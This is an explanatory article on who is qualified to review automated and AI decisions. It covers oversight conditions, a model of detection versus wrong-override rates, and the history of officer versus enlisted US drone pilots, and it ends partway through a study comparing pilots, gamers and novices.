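# Who should review AI decisions, and what qualifications human oversight requires

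## What a qualified reviewer is supposed to add

Organisations use automated systems to make or propose decisions about loans, diagnoses, welfare benefits and the removal of online posts. Laws and company policies often require a person to check the result but seldom specify who that should be. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), states that a "token gesture" is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. It is less clear what the reviewer should be competent in. A hospital with a new diagnostic tool could appoint a specialist physician, a nurse who knows the patients, or a technician who knows the software.

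A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check, approve or override an automated system's output. Some reviewers are a *human in the loop*, who must act or approve before the system's decision takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this person to a gate. A person *on* the loop can step in to stop or change what the system does, but it carries on by default. The difference can be as small as a software setting. For example, an operator is in the loop if the computer waits for their approval, and on the loop if it acts after thirty seconds unless they object.

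Putting a person in the loop does not ensure oversight. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee it, as Baum and Laux point out. This is *nominal review*, which exists on paper but has little chance of changing any result. In *substantive review*, the person can notice a wrong output and change the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for advertising a human in the loop who has no evident effect on decisions.

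Review can also gradually become a formality without anyone intending it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with too little checking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's candidate answers to questions on which it had low confidence adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. A reliable system makes the problem worse, because a reviewer who has seen it be right for a month has good reason to pay attention to something else.

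### Six things "qualified" can mean

A job advertisement for a reviewer may run together several different things:

- A *credential* is a formal qualification, such as a pilot certificate, a medical licence or specialty board certification.
- *Rank* is a person's place in a hierarchy: officer or enlisted, employee or contractor.
- *Decision authority* is the recognised power to reject or change the system's output.
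- *Domain expertise* is knowledge of the subject, such as flying, medicine, or a language and its politics.
- *System knowledge* is knowledge of how a particular automated system works and where it tends to fail.
- Knowledge of the people affected is the least formal of the six. A moderator may need it to tell whether a word is an insult or a joke in the community that uses it.

Domain expertise and knowledge of the AI system often come together, so organisations treat one as a stand-in for the other. But a medical licence, though decent evidence of domain expertise, is no evidence that a doctor understands software the hospital installed last year.

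Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Client advisers had the formal power to override the category, but according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above, so even the advisers' authority was limited in practice.

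The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were professionals with full control of the aircraft, but they were inadequately trained on MCAS, the software that automatically adjusted the plane's stabiliser. When MCAS unexpectedly pushed the nose down, they hesitated or struggled to override it, which the EDPS counts among the causes of the two fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. More experience of ordinary flying would not obviously have helped them understand what MCAS was doing.

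### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They derive four conditions a person must meet to do this reliably, rather than listing attributes of a good candidate.

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can change the system or its effects. A reviewer whose stop button does not work lacks this power, and so does one whose objections nobody ever acts on. Sterz and colleagues call such options "pseudo-options".

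*Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. This knowledge need not be perfect, and in some roles it must include social or cultural matters.

*Self-control* means the person can choose a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion and boredom undermine it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight fails even when the watcher is capable. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone.

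*Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risks, giving due weight to everyone's interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, shows how this condition can fail even when the others are met. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had both the power and the understanding to override the system, but management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees approved the notices without proper review.

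On this view, a person is effective if and only if all four conditions hold well enough for the job. The first three together amount to moral responsibility, so a reviewer without real power or adequate information is not morally responsible for the errors that get through, even if the employer's organisation chart lists them as responsible.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list of conditions. Being competent at a task means roughly knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the conditions already cover. They treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the conditions and keep meeting them. The same reasoning applies to credentials, which are one step further removed because a credential is evidence that its holder once had a certain competence.

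Of the four conditions, a credential is most likely to supply epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues expect a physician with long experience of a disease to recognise a wrong diagnosis more readily than one with little, and they add that domain expertise may sometimes bring more causal power too. A licence most clearly adds causal power where a law or an employer reserves the final decision for licence holders. It doesn't improve a reviewer's self-control at the end of a long shift. Its effect on intentions is harder to predict. Professional duties and the fear of losing the licence may make a reviewer more careful, but the same person may work for an employer with a financial interest in the answer. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who must file a report after every override may override less.

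Sterz and colleagues think training for the oversight task itself could serve all four conditions. A trainee can practise on real system failures, learn to notice lapses of attention, rehearse intervening and learn the purpose of the job. This is one reason organisations sometimes consider oversight specialists as an alternative to domain experts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also describes this choice.

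*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a later definition that puts more weight on the organisation. Participants in a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, wrote it. The paper defines human oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

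Two parts of this affect hiring. "Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the oversight role and train the person in it. The work may also be distributed, so no single employee needs all six kinds of qualification. An operator can watch individual outputs while a domain expert takes the borderline cases and developers track the system's behaviour over months. Gaube and colleagues list "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the fundamental questions that still need answers.

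### When review helps and when it does harm

If reviewers are judged by whether they reduce harm, their value depends on two rates. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The *wrong-override rate*, f, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. People who argue for human review tend to be thinking of the detection rate.

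Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The reviewer misses 50(1 − d) of those errors and spoils 950f of the correct outputs, so the number of errors that remain is

50(1 − d) + 950f.

| Reviewer | System errors missed | New errors added | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review, or d = 0 and f = 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| d = 60%, f = 2% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| d = 60%, f = 4% | 20 | 38 | 58 |
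| d = 80%, f = 2% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| d = 80%, f = 6% | 10 | 57 | 67 |

A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors sounds useful, and with a wrong-override rate of 2% is useful. At 4% the organisation would do better with no reviewer at all. Review helps only if

50(1 − d) + 950f < 50,

which simplifies to 950f < 50d, or d > 19f. The 19 is just the number of correct outputs for each wrong one. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to spoil fewer than about 5.3% of the correct outputs to be worth having.

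The first row of the table also describes purely nominal review, in which the reviewer never changes a decision. Such review leaves the number of errors unchanged, but it costs money and gives false assurance. A reviewer increases the number of errors only if they have real power to override decisions and poor judgment about when to use it.

A useful qualification must therefore raise d without raising f too much. This is hard because the easiest way to catch more errors is to become more suspicious of everything, which raises both rates. In the last two rows of the table, both reviewers catch 80% of the errors, but one can tell good outputs from bad and the other mostly distrusts the machine. A training course that only warned people about AI mistakes could easily produce the second kind of reviewer.

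The condition also becomes harder to meet as systems improve. If the system errs on 10 cases in 1,000 instead of 50, the condition becomes d > 99f. The reviewer who earlier cut the errors from 50 to 39 would now raise them from 10 to about 24, with the same d = 60% and f = 2%.

Experiments have found losses of this kind. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time. They scored 76%, so they would have done better by copying the model. A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, as summarised by Wilson and colleagues, found that humans and AI together performed significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the human and to improve it otherwise. One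 reason may be that a strong system makes few errors for a reviewer to catch and gives many right answers that a reviewer could wrongly overrule.

A face recognition study has measured both rates. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 volunteers to judge pairs of photographs that four commercial algorithms had scored as similar. The volunteers received no training in face comparison for the study. Each judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person. They rejected 91.5% of the false matches from the most lenient security band and 79% from the strictest. They also rejected 33% of the true matches, counting "not sure" as a rejection. Taken at face value, the 79% and 33% would mean that review reduces total errors only if at least about 29% of an algorithm's matches are false.

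These two rates should be read with some caution. The researchers chose hard pairs of both kinds, so people would probably recognise ordinary true matches more often, and the surplus of mismatched pairs may have nudged them towards answering "different". The volunteers also did not see the algorithm's verdict, so automation bias could not lower their detection rate. The comparison between algorithms is perhaps more useful to an employer. The four were similarly accurate, yet the rate at which people accepted false matches varied nearly twofold between them. The two rates therefore depend on both the person and the system, and an employer cannot learn them from a CV.

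An employer also cannot infer these rates from how often reviewers intervene. The reviewer with d = 60% and f = 2% makes 49 overrides in 1,000 cases, 19 of them wrong. At f = 4%, the reviewer makes 68 overrides, more than half of them wrong, and looks more diligent but catches no more errors. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests error detection rate and override frequency as measures of oversight. Neither shows how many overrides were mistakes, but the checklist also recommends that organisations record and analyse every override, which could reveal this.

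This assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is rarely true. A clinic that misses a breast cancer may lose a patient, while a bank that wrongly flags a legitimate payment as fraud annoys a customer. If leaving a system error uncorrected does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the condition in the original example relaxes from d > 19f to d > 1.9f, and the reviewer with d = 60% and f = 4% becomes well worth employing. If wrong overrides do more harm, the condition becomes stricter. Two organisations could therefore measure the same rates for the same applicant and be right to make opposite decisions.

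## Officers or enlisted personnel at the controls of US military drones

The US Air Force long allowed only commissioned officers to fly its drones, and at first they also had to be trained pilots of crewed aircraft. The Army gave the same kind of job to enlisted soldiers and did not teach them to fly crewed aircraft. Commissioned officers lead units, while enlisted personnel make up most of the force. Sergeants and other senior enlisted members are noncommissioned officers (NCOs), who supervise others without holding a commission.

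Much of a drone pilot's work is supervising automation. The RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies above 50,000 feet, follows a flight plan that a mission planner has programmed. The pilot watches for faults and can respond by selecting an automated option such as "abort" or "change altitude". For *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operator Qualifications*, Weeks (2000) interviewed the manufacturer's operators during the drone's flight tests. They believed that flying crewed aircraft had taught them to imagine themselves inside the drone, which helped them notice irregularities and decide whether to override the plan. This is domain expertise, which a person can have at any rank. The operators' draft syllabus assumed a student with an instrument rating (a qualification to fly by instruments alone) and more than 500 flight hours, requirements that a civilian pilot could meet.

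### Who held which post around 2000

Weeks worked for the Air Force Research Laboratory and did the survey because the Air Force was 855 pilots short. People inside and outside the service had noticed that the Navy, Marine Corps and Army flew drones with enlisted crews. The table lists the crew rules Weeks found. Enlisted grades run from E-1, the most junior, to E-9, and the training times, in weeks, are for special drone training.

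| Drone | Flies it from the control station | Steers take-off and landing by eye | Operates the sensors | Commands the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy Pioneer | Enlisted, E-5 or above; 8 weeks | Enlisted, E-5 or above; 24 weeks | Enlisted, E-4 or above; 8 weeks | Aviation officer |
| Marine Corps Pioneer | Enlisted, any grade; 8 weeks | Enlisted, E-5 or above; 19 weeks | Enlisted, any grade; 8 weeks | Aviation officer |
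| Army Hunter | Enlisted, E-3 or above; 23 weeks | Enlisted, typically E-5; 16 weeks | Enlisted, E-3 or above; 23 weeks | NCO, typically E-6 |
| Air Force Predator | Officer: a pilot, or a navigator with a commercial licence and instrument rating; 9 weeks | No such post | Enlisted, typically E-3; 9 weeks | Officer |
| Air Force Global Hawk (in development) | Officer and pilot recommended | No such post | Not yet decided | Officer recommended |

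The nine weeks understate how long Predator pilots trained, because they came on top of about a year of flight school and further training on a crewed aircraft. By contrast, the British Army trained a soldier to control its Phoenix drone in three weeks. The controller had no joystick and picked manoeuvres, such as a figure of eight, from a menu.

The Navy and Marine Corps used a kind of compromise in which an enlisted pilot flew the aircraft and an aviation officer took responsibility for the mission. Army crews had no officers. The Predator was the only drone in the survey on which one person could be both pilot and mission commander, and the most senior pilot on the shift generally held both roles.

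### The case for officers

Air Force headquarters officials said they thought officers were more appropriate than enlisted personnel as drone pilots because the aircraft fly in complex airspace and, in some cases, fire missiles. They gave these reasons to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and published them in *Air Force* (2014).

The airspace argument is sound but limited. In March 1999 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian aviation regulator, issued a notice that drones outside restricted airspace count as aircraft, so their pilots needed the same ratings as other pilots there. The Pioneer and the Hunter stayed below 15,000 feet and within about 145 nautical miles of the pilot, so they could remain in restricted areas, where nobody needed an instrument rating. The Predator could reach 25,000 feet and fly 400 nautical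 miles away, but it had to fly under instrument rules to use that altitude and range. Weeks concluded that the FAA's position supported the Air Force's policy.

The FAA rule and the Predator's weapons are better reasons for keeping the Air Force's requirement than for creating it. The FAA rule called for an instrument rating, which a sergeant can earn, and the Air Force's requirement was already in a training syllabus of February 1998, before the FAA notice. The Predator carried no missiles until 2002, so weapons cannot explain the original requirement either.

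The argument from weapons is roughly that whoever releases a missile may kill the wrong people, so the person at the controls should command the crew, answer for the result, and be able to object. A sergeant who doubts a target may have to say so to people who outrank them. Marine aviation officers told Weeks that mission commanders should be officers because officers had more credibility with the authorities who assigned the missions. A commission might therefore add what Sterz and colleagues, in their account of effective oversight, call causal power, because others are more likely to act on what an officer says. This seems the best argument for requiring rank itself, since extra flight training would not give an enlisted operator the same standing. However, Weeks reports this as the officers' own view and gives no measurements of how often their credibility changed a mission.

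Weeks found another argument, about how armed forces innovate, "compelling". The political scientist Stephen Rosen had studied the adoption of new methods such as carrier aviation and amphibious warfare. He found that they took hold when respected senior officers backed them and created promotion routes for the junior officers who specialised in them. If this also holds for drones, a service that leaves them entirely to enlisted crews may have nobody with the influence to change doctrine. That would justify having some officers in drone units, but it would hardly justify requiring every drone pilot to be an officer.

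### Flying a drone and authorising force

American rules on the use of force mostly distinguish between military personnel and civilians. According to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017), Defense Department policy reserves combat operations for military personnel. That includes enlisted soldiers, whom the Army assigns to fly the armed MQ-1C Gray Eagle. The officer-only rule was therefore Air Force policy, not a general requirement for armed drones.

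Both services have also hired contractors to fly government-owned drones, but only unarmed ones on intelligence and surveillance missions. However well they fly, the contractors lack the authority to use a laser designator, the device that marks a target. An Air Force official who oversaw such units told GAO that they sometimes lost targets because the contractors could not help pinpoint them.

Someone can also fly an armed drone without deciding whether to attack. The pilot keeps the aircraft in position, and another officer in the crew or a commander elsewhere may approve the strike. A service that divides the job this way can require high rank for approving strikes and choose pilots on other grounds. The Air Force usually made the senior Predator pilot the mission commander, so its view about who should command also determined who could fly. Weeks notes that an officer from outside aviation,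 such as an intelligence officer, could command a Predator mission instead.

Even when the job is divided, the pilot still has to exercise some judgment about force. A pilot who has watched a compound for hours may be the first to see a child walk into it, and must then be willing to speak up and able to get others to listen. Holding a commission might make that more likely. The Army's use of enlisted crews on armed drones shows that a service can operate them without officers at the controls, but it doesn't show how often those crews' warnings are ignored.

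### Dropping the pilot's training and keeping the commission

Until 2009 the Air Force relied solely on pilots of crewed aircraft to fly its drones. Demand from commanders in the field then grew faster than the supply of pilots. In 2010 the service created a separate career for drone pilots, who were still officers but did not qualify on crewed aircraft. The Global Hawk operators thought that qualification helped them notice trouble. The next section covers experiments on flight experience, which bear on whether the Air Force lost anything of value by dropping the requirement.

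Training specialised drone pilots saved money. The Air Force told GAO that undergraduate training cost about $65,000 for a specialised drone pilot, compared with an average of $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft. The Air Force could make this saving with officers alone, although people who argue for enlisted pilots sometimes cite cost. Enlisted trainees later took the same course as officers, so any further saving would have to come mainly from lower pay.

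The shortage of pilots is a better argument for letting enlisted personnel fly drones. In the 2013 fiscal year the Air Force wanted 179 new drone pilots and recruited 110. That December it had 1,366, about 85% of the 1,600 it considered necessary. The shortage affected the quality of supervision as well as the number of flights. The Air Force's standard was ten pilots for each round-the-clock drone patrol, but units had between seven and eight and a half, and at times only six. In 2015 the Secretary of the Air Force said that drone pilots flew six days in a row and worked 13 to 14 hours a day on average. An officer at the end of such a week may be worse at supervising an autopilot than a rested sergeant. The officer-only rule excluded most of the people in the service, though it was not the only cause of the shortage.

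Enlisted specialists might also have stayed longer in the job. In March 2016, 37% of the Air Force's drone pilot posts were filled by pilots of crewed aircraft on temporary assignment. GAO pointed out that when these pilots went back to their old aircraft, the drone units lost what the pilots had learned about operating drones.

### The enlisted Global Hawk pilots

Losey (2015) reported in *Enlisted pilots?* that even command chiefs, who are senior enlisted leaders, disagreed about letting enlisted airmen fly drones. On 17 December 2015 the Air Force announced that it would allow this. Air & Space Forces Magazine described the decision as the latest step to relieve the strain on an undermanned drone force.

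The Air Force let enlisted pilots fly the Global Hawk, but not the armed MQ-1 Predator or MQ-9 Reaper, which did most of its drone work. In the U.S. Air Force's *AF introduces enlisted Global Hawk pilots*, officials called the Global Hawk community the most stable of the drone forces and compared the plan to the earlier introduction of enlisted crews into satellite operations. The chief of staff, General Mark Welsh, said that enlisted pilots would fly "under the supervision of rated officers", meaning officers qualified to fly, and that the results would inform decisions about other aircraft.

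The Air Force picked the first ten enlisted trainees in 2016. They started on a light aircraft, then moved on to instrument qualification, drone fundamentals and the Global Hawk. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they would finish as rated, instrument-qualified pilots. The Air Force thus addressed the airspace argument by giving enlisted airmen the qualification that the airspace required.

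A selection board for later trainees drew more than 800 applicants, compared with the 200 or so that the ordinary flying training board normally gets, according to Bailey in *305 make next cut for enlisted RPA pilot selection*. Officials advanced 305 to the next phase. Air Force Times (2017) reported that the board considered 185 candidates in February 2017 and chose 30, and that the Air Force hoped to have 100 enlisted pilots within four years. The following board had 131 applicants for 30 places (Air Force Times, 2017). Interest had fallen, but the Air Force still had more than its target of three applicants per place.

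The first three enlisted pilots completed undergraduate drone training on 5 May 2017. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Enlisted Airmen Complete Undergraduate RPA Training Program* noted that a fourth had withdrawn near the start. One of the three was a distinguished graduate in a class of 20 with 17 officers. By that August, seven of the initial group had finished, and *Top graduating Air Force pilot is another enlisted first* (Martin, 2017) reported that a staff sergeant and former aircraft loadmaster had come top of his class.

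In September 2019, an all-enlisted crew launched and recovered a Global Hawk on deployment for the first time, at Al Dhafra Air Base in the United Arab Emirates. All-enlisted crews flew again afterwards, but not often. *All-enlisted RPA crew operates out of ADAB* (Thornbury, 2019) quotes Master Sergeant Michael Hoover, one of the unit's pilots, as saying that "with high level training, rank does not matter, only ability". The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Enlisted RPA Pilots* draws almost the same conclusion from the programme as a whole.

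That conclusion is probably right about flying, but the programme supports a narrower version. The Air Force had carefully selected the enlisted pilots from volunteers, and several already had years of experience in aviation jobs. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Thompson, whose squadron trained them, told Air Education and Training Command that officers and enlisted airmen went through exactly the same training. Their success is good evidence that a commission is unnecessary for learning to fly a Global Hawk. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the Air Force opened the job to enlisted recruits in general, and almost no evidence about weapons, since the aircraft carried none. Class rankings are also a poor substitute for a record of how often each group caught a fault in flight or overrode a sound flight plan.

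### What the services tested

In 2012, before the programme began, the House intelligence committee urged the Air Force to study the other services' experience with enlisted operators and evaluate whether using them would degrade performance. Two years later, GAO found that the Air Force had at times considered using enlisted and civilian pilots but had never formally evaluated the idea, and recommended that it conduct an evaluation.

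The Air Force responded by training enlisted pilots. In March 2018 it told Congress that 11 were flying operational missions and 30 more were in training. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented because the service was now using another source of pilots. Closing it was reasonable given GAO's concern with shortages, but the Air Force still had no published comparison of how well officers and enlisted pilots did the job.

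GAO's 2017 report examined the broader question of how to mix military personnel, federal civilians and contractors. Neither the Air Force nor the Army had evaluated its mix, even though both had acquired armed drones since they first set up these jobs. An Air Force official said the service had been focusing on its pilot shortage, and Army officials said their current workforce was meeting requirements. Both services submitted evaluations in 2018 after the Defense Department told them to. As GAO describes it, though, the request concerned costs and which posts needed military personnel at all, so a service could answer it fully without comparing officers with enlisted personnel.

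The Air Force and the Army also selected drone pilots differently. A project that the Office of Naval Research started in 2014 identified 78 abilities that matter for drone pilots, such as spatial orientation and attention to detail. The Air Force's selection tests measured 45 of them, and its researchers had checked that the tests predicted who would complete drone training. The Army used its general aptitude test for enlisted recruits, which measured three of the 78, and could not show GAO that the scores predicted success in training or on the job.

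In its defence, the Army said that 98% of its students graduated. But other Army officials told GAO that senior leaders pressed the school to get candidates through, in some cases because units needed people, so the graduation rate is weak evidence of ability. The Army took no action on the recommendation to validate its test, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

Such differences make it hard to judge the effect of rank by comparing the services' results. In fiscal year 2015, 61 of 73 Army drone units flew less than half of the Army's annual minimum of 340 training hours, and Army officials said training shortfalls had contributed to the drones' high mishap rate. If Army crews did worse than Air Force crews, the cause could be a lack of practice, a different aircraft or the selection test. A fair comparison would need officers and enlisted pilots with similar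 training on the same aircraft, which is roughly what the Global Hawk squadrons had.

The Navy had already found that choosing the right person matters more than choosing the right rank. Biggerstaff, Blower and colleagues, in *The Development and Initial Validation of the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) External Pilot...*, studied the enlisted crews who flew the Pioneer. The services had set no medical or performance standards for entry to the training course, and some students arrived with night blindness or too weak a grip. Marginal students got extra weeks of training, but some still reached their units without the skills they needed. Most of the preventable mishaps involved the external pilot, who landed the aircraft by eye. The researchers tried a two-hour computer test that included steering a cursor while listening for numbers in one ear. Scores on the tracking tasks correlated strongly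 with flying performance, although the sample was only eight students and six qualified pilots. The researchers found no comparable need to screen the internal pilot, who mostly watched an autopilot.

### Careers and pay

The dispute was also about who got a flying career, which an organisation can decide without learning anything about skill. Drone flying was not clearly attractive to officers, because some in the Air Force looked down on it and drone pilots had low promotion rates. GAO recommended that the Air Force analyse whether the job itself was hurting their chances of promotion, but the Air Force never did. In 2016 it raised the maximum retention bonus for drone pilots to $35,000 a year, after asking Congress to authorise $60,000 for pilots of crewed aircraft. For enlisted airmen, drone flying was a rare chance to become a pilot. Basic military pay still depends on rank, but according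 to a Fox News headline, enlisted drone pilots get the same bonus pay as officers.

The Air Force ended its enlisted pilot programme as it retired most of its Global Hawks, the only aircraft those pilots could fly. It was retiring them partly because it doubted that the aircraft could survive modern air defences. As late as August 2021, the service's top enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant JoAnne Bass, was praising the enlisted pilots and talking about expansion. That November, Bass and the chief of staff, General Charles Brown, wrote to the pilots with plans for moving them to other work. There were about 75 of them, short of the target of 100, according to The War Zone's *Enlisted Pilots Operating Global Hawk Drones Could Soon Be A Thing Of The Past*. Restricting them to one aircraft had kept the experiment cautious, but it also made the programme easy to close.

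The pilots could apply to become officers, which required a college degree, or move to enlisted jobs such as flight engineer. In 2022 they complained that neither route was working. In a draft letter obtained by Air Force Times, they described waiting eight months to be asked for their preferences. Some who met the criteria for a commission were immediately refused. Many did not qualify for most of the nearly 60 careers on offer, often because they were too senior. Bass said that this "was not the intent" and that each pilot would get the options in the original letter. The Air Force let some become officers on the condition that they remain drone pilots.

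By then, the shortage that had led the Air Force to open the job to them was over. According to GAO, the Air Force has had more drone pilots than authorised posts since 2022, and by May 2024 it had 15% more. It had also stopped borrowing pilots from crewed aircraft. The Army kept its enlisted operators, and in October 2020 it split their single specialty in two, one for the Gray Eagle and one for the smaller Shadow, so that soldiers could specialise in one system.

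Terrill reported in *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition* (October 2026) that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, was looking for about 100 drone pilots for a competition and planned a standing registry of operators from all the services. If the organisers record rank and training alongside the scores, they could compare pilots from different services on the same tasks.

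## Pilots, gamers and novices compared in drone control tests

To measure how much flying crewed aircraft helps drone operators, researchers have had pilots, video game players and novices control the same simulated drone. Pilots learn faster than the other groups when they have to fly and land the drone by hand. Their advantage is smaller, and may not exist, when an autopilot flies and the person only decides whether to step in.

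### Learning to fly the Predator by hand

Schreiber, Lyon and colleagues (2002) ran the most direct test, on a Predator simulator, for the Air Force Research Laboratory. McCarley and Wickens, in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, summarise it. There were seven groups:

- experienced Predator pilots
- experienced Air Force pilots selected to move to the Predator
- recent graduates of training on the T-38, a fast jet trainer
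- recent graduates of training on the T-1, a trainer for future transport and tanker pilots
- civilian students who had just finished instrument training
- civilian students who had just met the requirements for a private licence
- officer cadets who had never flown

Everyone practised basic manoeuvres and landings until they reached a set standard, then flew 30 reconnaissance missions. The researchers recorded how many practice trials each person needed and how long each person kept the drone's sensor on the target during the missions.

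The Predator pilots needed the fewest trials and the cadets the most. The pilots selected for the Predator and the civilian instrument students both needed fewer than the T-1 graduates, even though the T-1 graduates had been through military flight school. On the reconnaissance missions, the Predator pilots, the selected pilots and the T-38 graduates kept the sensor on target for longer than everyone else. The cadets did worse than all four military groups, even though they had by then reached the same standard on the basic manoeuvres.

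Flight experience therefore helped, but a military pilot qualification was a poor guide to how much. The researchers suggest that the T-38 graduates may have outperformed the T-1 graduates because the T-38 handled more like a Predator. The Air Force may also have assigned different kinds of students to the two aircraft.

The benefit also seems to level off early. Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005) cites an Air Force Research Laboratory finding that 150 to 200 flight hours gave most pilots the stick-and-rudder skills for basic Predator manoeuvres and landings. More experienced pilots did not do significantly better on these tasks. They may even have to unlearn some habits, such as relying on the feel of the aircraft's motion and peripheral vision when landing.

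Barnes and colleagues (2000), by contrast, concluded that choosing trained pilots to operate the Army's Hunter would be of little value. They asked Hunter operators to rate the skills the job required, and the operators gave little importance to flying skills other than communication. McCarley and Wickens think the aircraft may explain part of the disagreement with Schreiber's team, because a Predator pilot used a stick and rudder while a Hunter operator set the flight parameters with knobs. The studies also used different kinds of evidence, since Schreiber's team measured performance while Barnes's team collected opinions from operators who may have had no cockpit experience to compare with.

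### The Air Force's trial of officers who were not pilots

In 2009 the Air Force began training officers from other careers to fly Predators and Reapers. It chose 20 captains from more than 70 volunteers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Eight passed the initial flight screening, which matched the usual pass rate for pilot candidates. General Stephen Lorenz, who ran the training command, said the Air Force would compare the graduates with traditionally trained drone pilots before deciding whether to continue.

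Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* (2010) describes the training course for remotely piloted aircraft (RPAs). Trainees first flew light aircraft for about 18 hours. They then spent ten weeks on instrument flying, including 36 simulator missions, and a month on sensors, weapons and mission planning before training on the drone itself.

After two classes, the Air Force raised the flying time from 18 to 37 hours to improve the trainees' situational awareness and flight discipline. Lieutenant Colonel Bryan Runkle, who directed development of the course, said that everyone was completing it but called the feedback "mixed". The Air Force had expected to need less time in the air, so the increase is some evidence that trainees learn something from real flying that they did not learn in the simulator.

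Graduates of ordinary pilot training who went straight to drones also had gaps, because they had not learned the terminology and combat planning that pilots learn in a first operational squadron. The Air Force created the month-long course to fill those gaps and taught both kinds of trainee together.

The service made the new route permanent in June 2010, before it had the comparison Lorenz had promised. The Air Force Research Laboratory was still collecting data on five classes of about ten students, and an official said it was too early to draw conclusions from so few people.

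A later comparison by the 11th Reconnaissance Squadron favoured flight experience. Among Predator and Reaper students, those from the drone-only course needed more check rides (test flights with an examiner) than those from traditional pilot training, according to Shephard Media's *AUVSI 2014* (2014). Major Jack Antedomenico called a private pilot licence "a necessary foundation for an RPA pilot".

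Antedomenico worked at Creech Air Force Base, where the Air Force taught launch and recovery, the part of the job with the most manual flying. More check rides mean slower or costlier training, but they do not show the graduates flew worse once qualified. A private licence takes far less flying than military pilot training, so the major's conclusion does not support going back to the old requirement.

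### Gamers at the controls

Video game players are an attractive alternative to pilots because there are so many of them. For *The Effects of Commercial Video Game Playing*, Triplett (2008) interviewed nine people about the skills involved in flying, gaming and operating the Predator drone. He concluded that frequent players learn new skills readily and do not depend on the physical cues that pilots get in a cockpit. The interviews can help researchers choose which skills to test, but they are not evidence of how well anyone would fly.

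McKinley, McIntire and Funke (2009) tested gamers, pilots and people with neither background. The tasks included a simulated Predator landing, a warship command exercise and a test of perception, according to *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)* (Pagan, Astwood and Phillips, 2014). Gamers and pilots did not differ significantly in controlling and landing the aircraft, and both did better than the third group. Gaming may teach some of the hand control that people usually credit to flying, or people with good hand control may be more likely to take up gaming.

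Later research on gamers is mixed. *Gaming experience predicts UAS operator performance and workload*, by Ferraro, Mouloua and colleagues (2022), bases that conclusion on simulated search-and-rescue missions. Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues found that gaming experience predicted drone operators' spatial ability but had no significant effect on their performance. In *Strategic Advantage in the sky. Gaming Expertise and Operational Efficiency*, Ramallo-Luna, González-Torre and colleagues report that gamers perceived a lower workload. That could help on a long shift, but an operator may also perceive a lower workload because they have missed something.

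### Deciding when to intervene

In *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017) tested a task closer to review. Their 60 participants supervised an automated cargo flight from Liverpool to Blackpool, shown as a 33-minute video. The participants were 15 professional pilots, 15 private pilots, 15 gamers and 15 people with no flying or gaming background.

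The flight paused for 21 events, three in each phase from taxiing to landing. The researchers had graded each event as low, medium or high danger. Participants had 45 seconds to choose one of three responses, which always included leaving the aircraft to the automation and taking manual control. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Two expert drone pilots had verified the best response to each event.

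| Group | Correct, out of 21 | Correct at high danger, out of 7 | Total confidence, out of 210 | Correlation of confidence with accuracy at high danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional pilots | 15.7 | 4.7 | 180 | 0.04 |
| Private pilots | 15.2 | 4.3 | 159 | 0.09 |
| Gamers | 14.8 | 4.1 | 173 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 13.5 | 4.1 | 147 | −0.10 |

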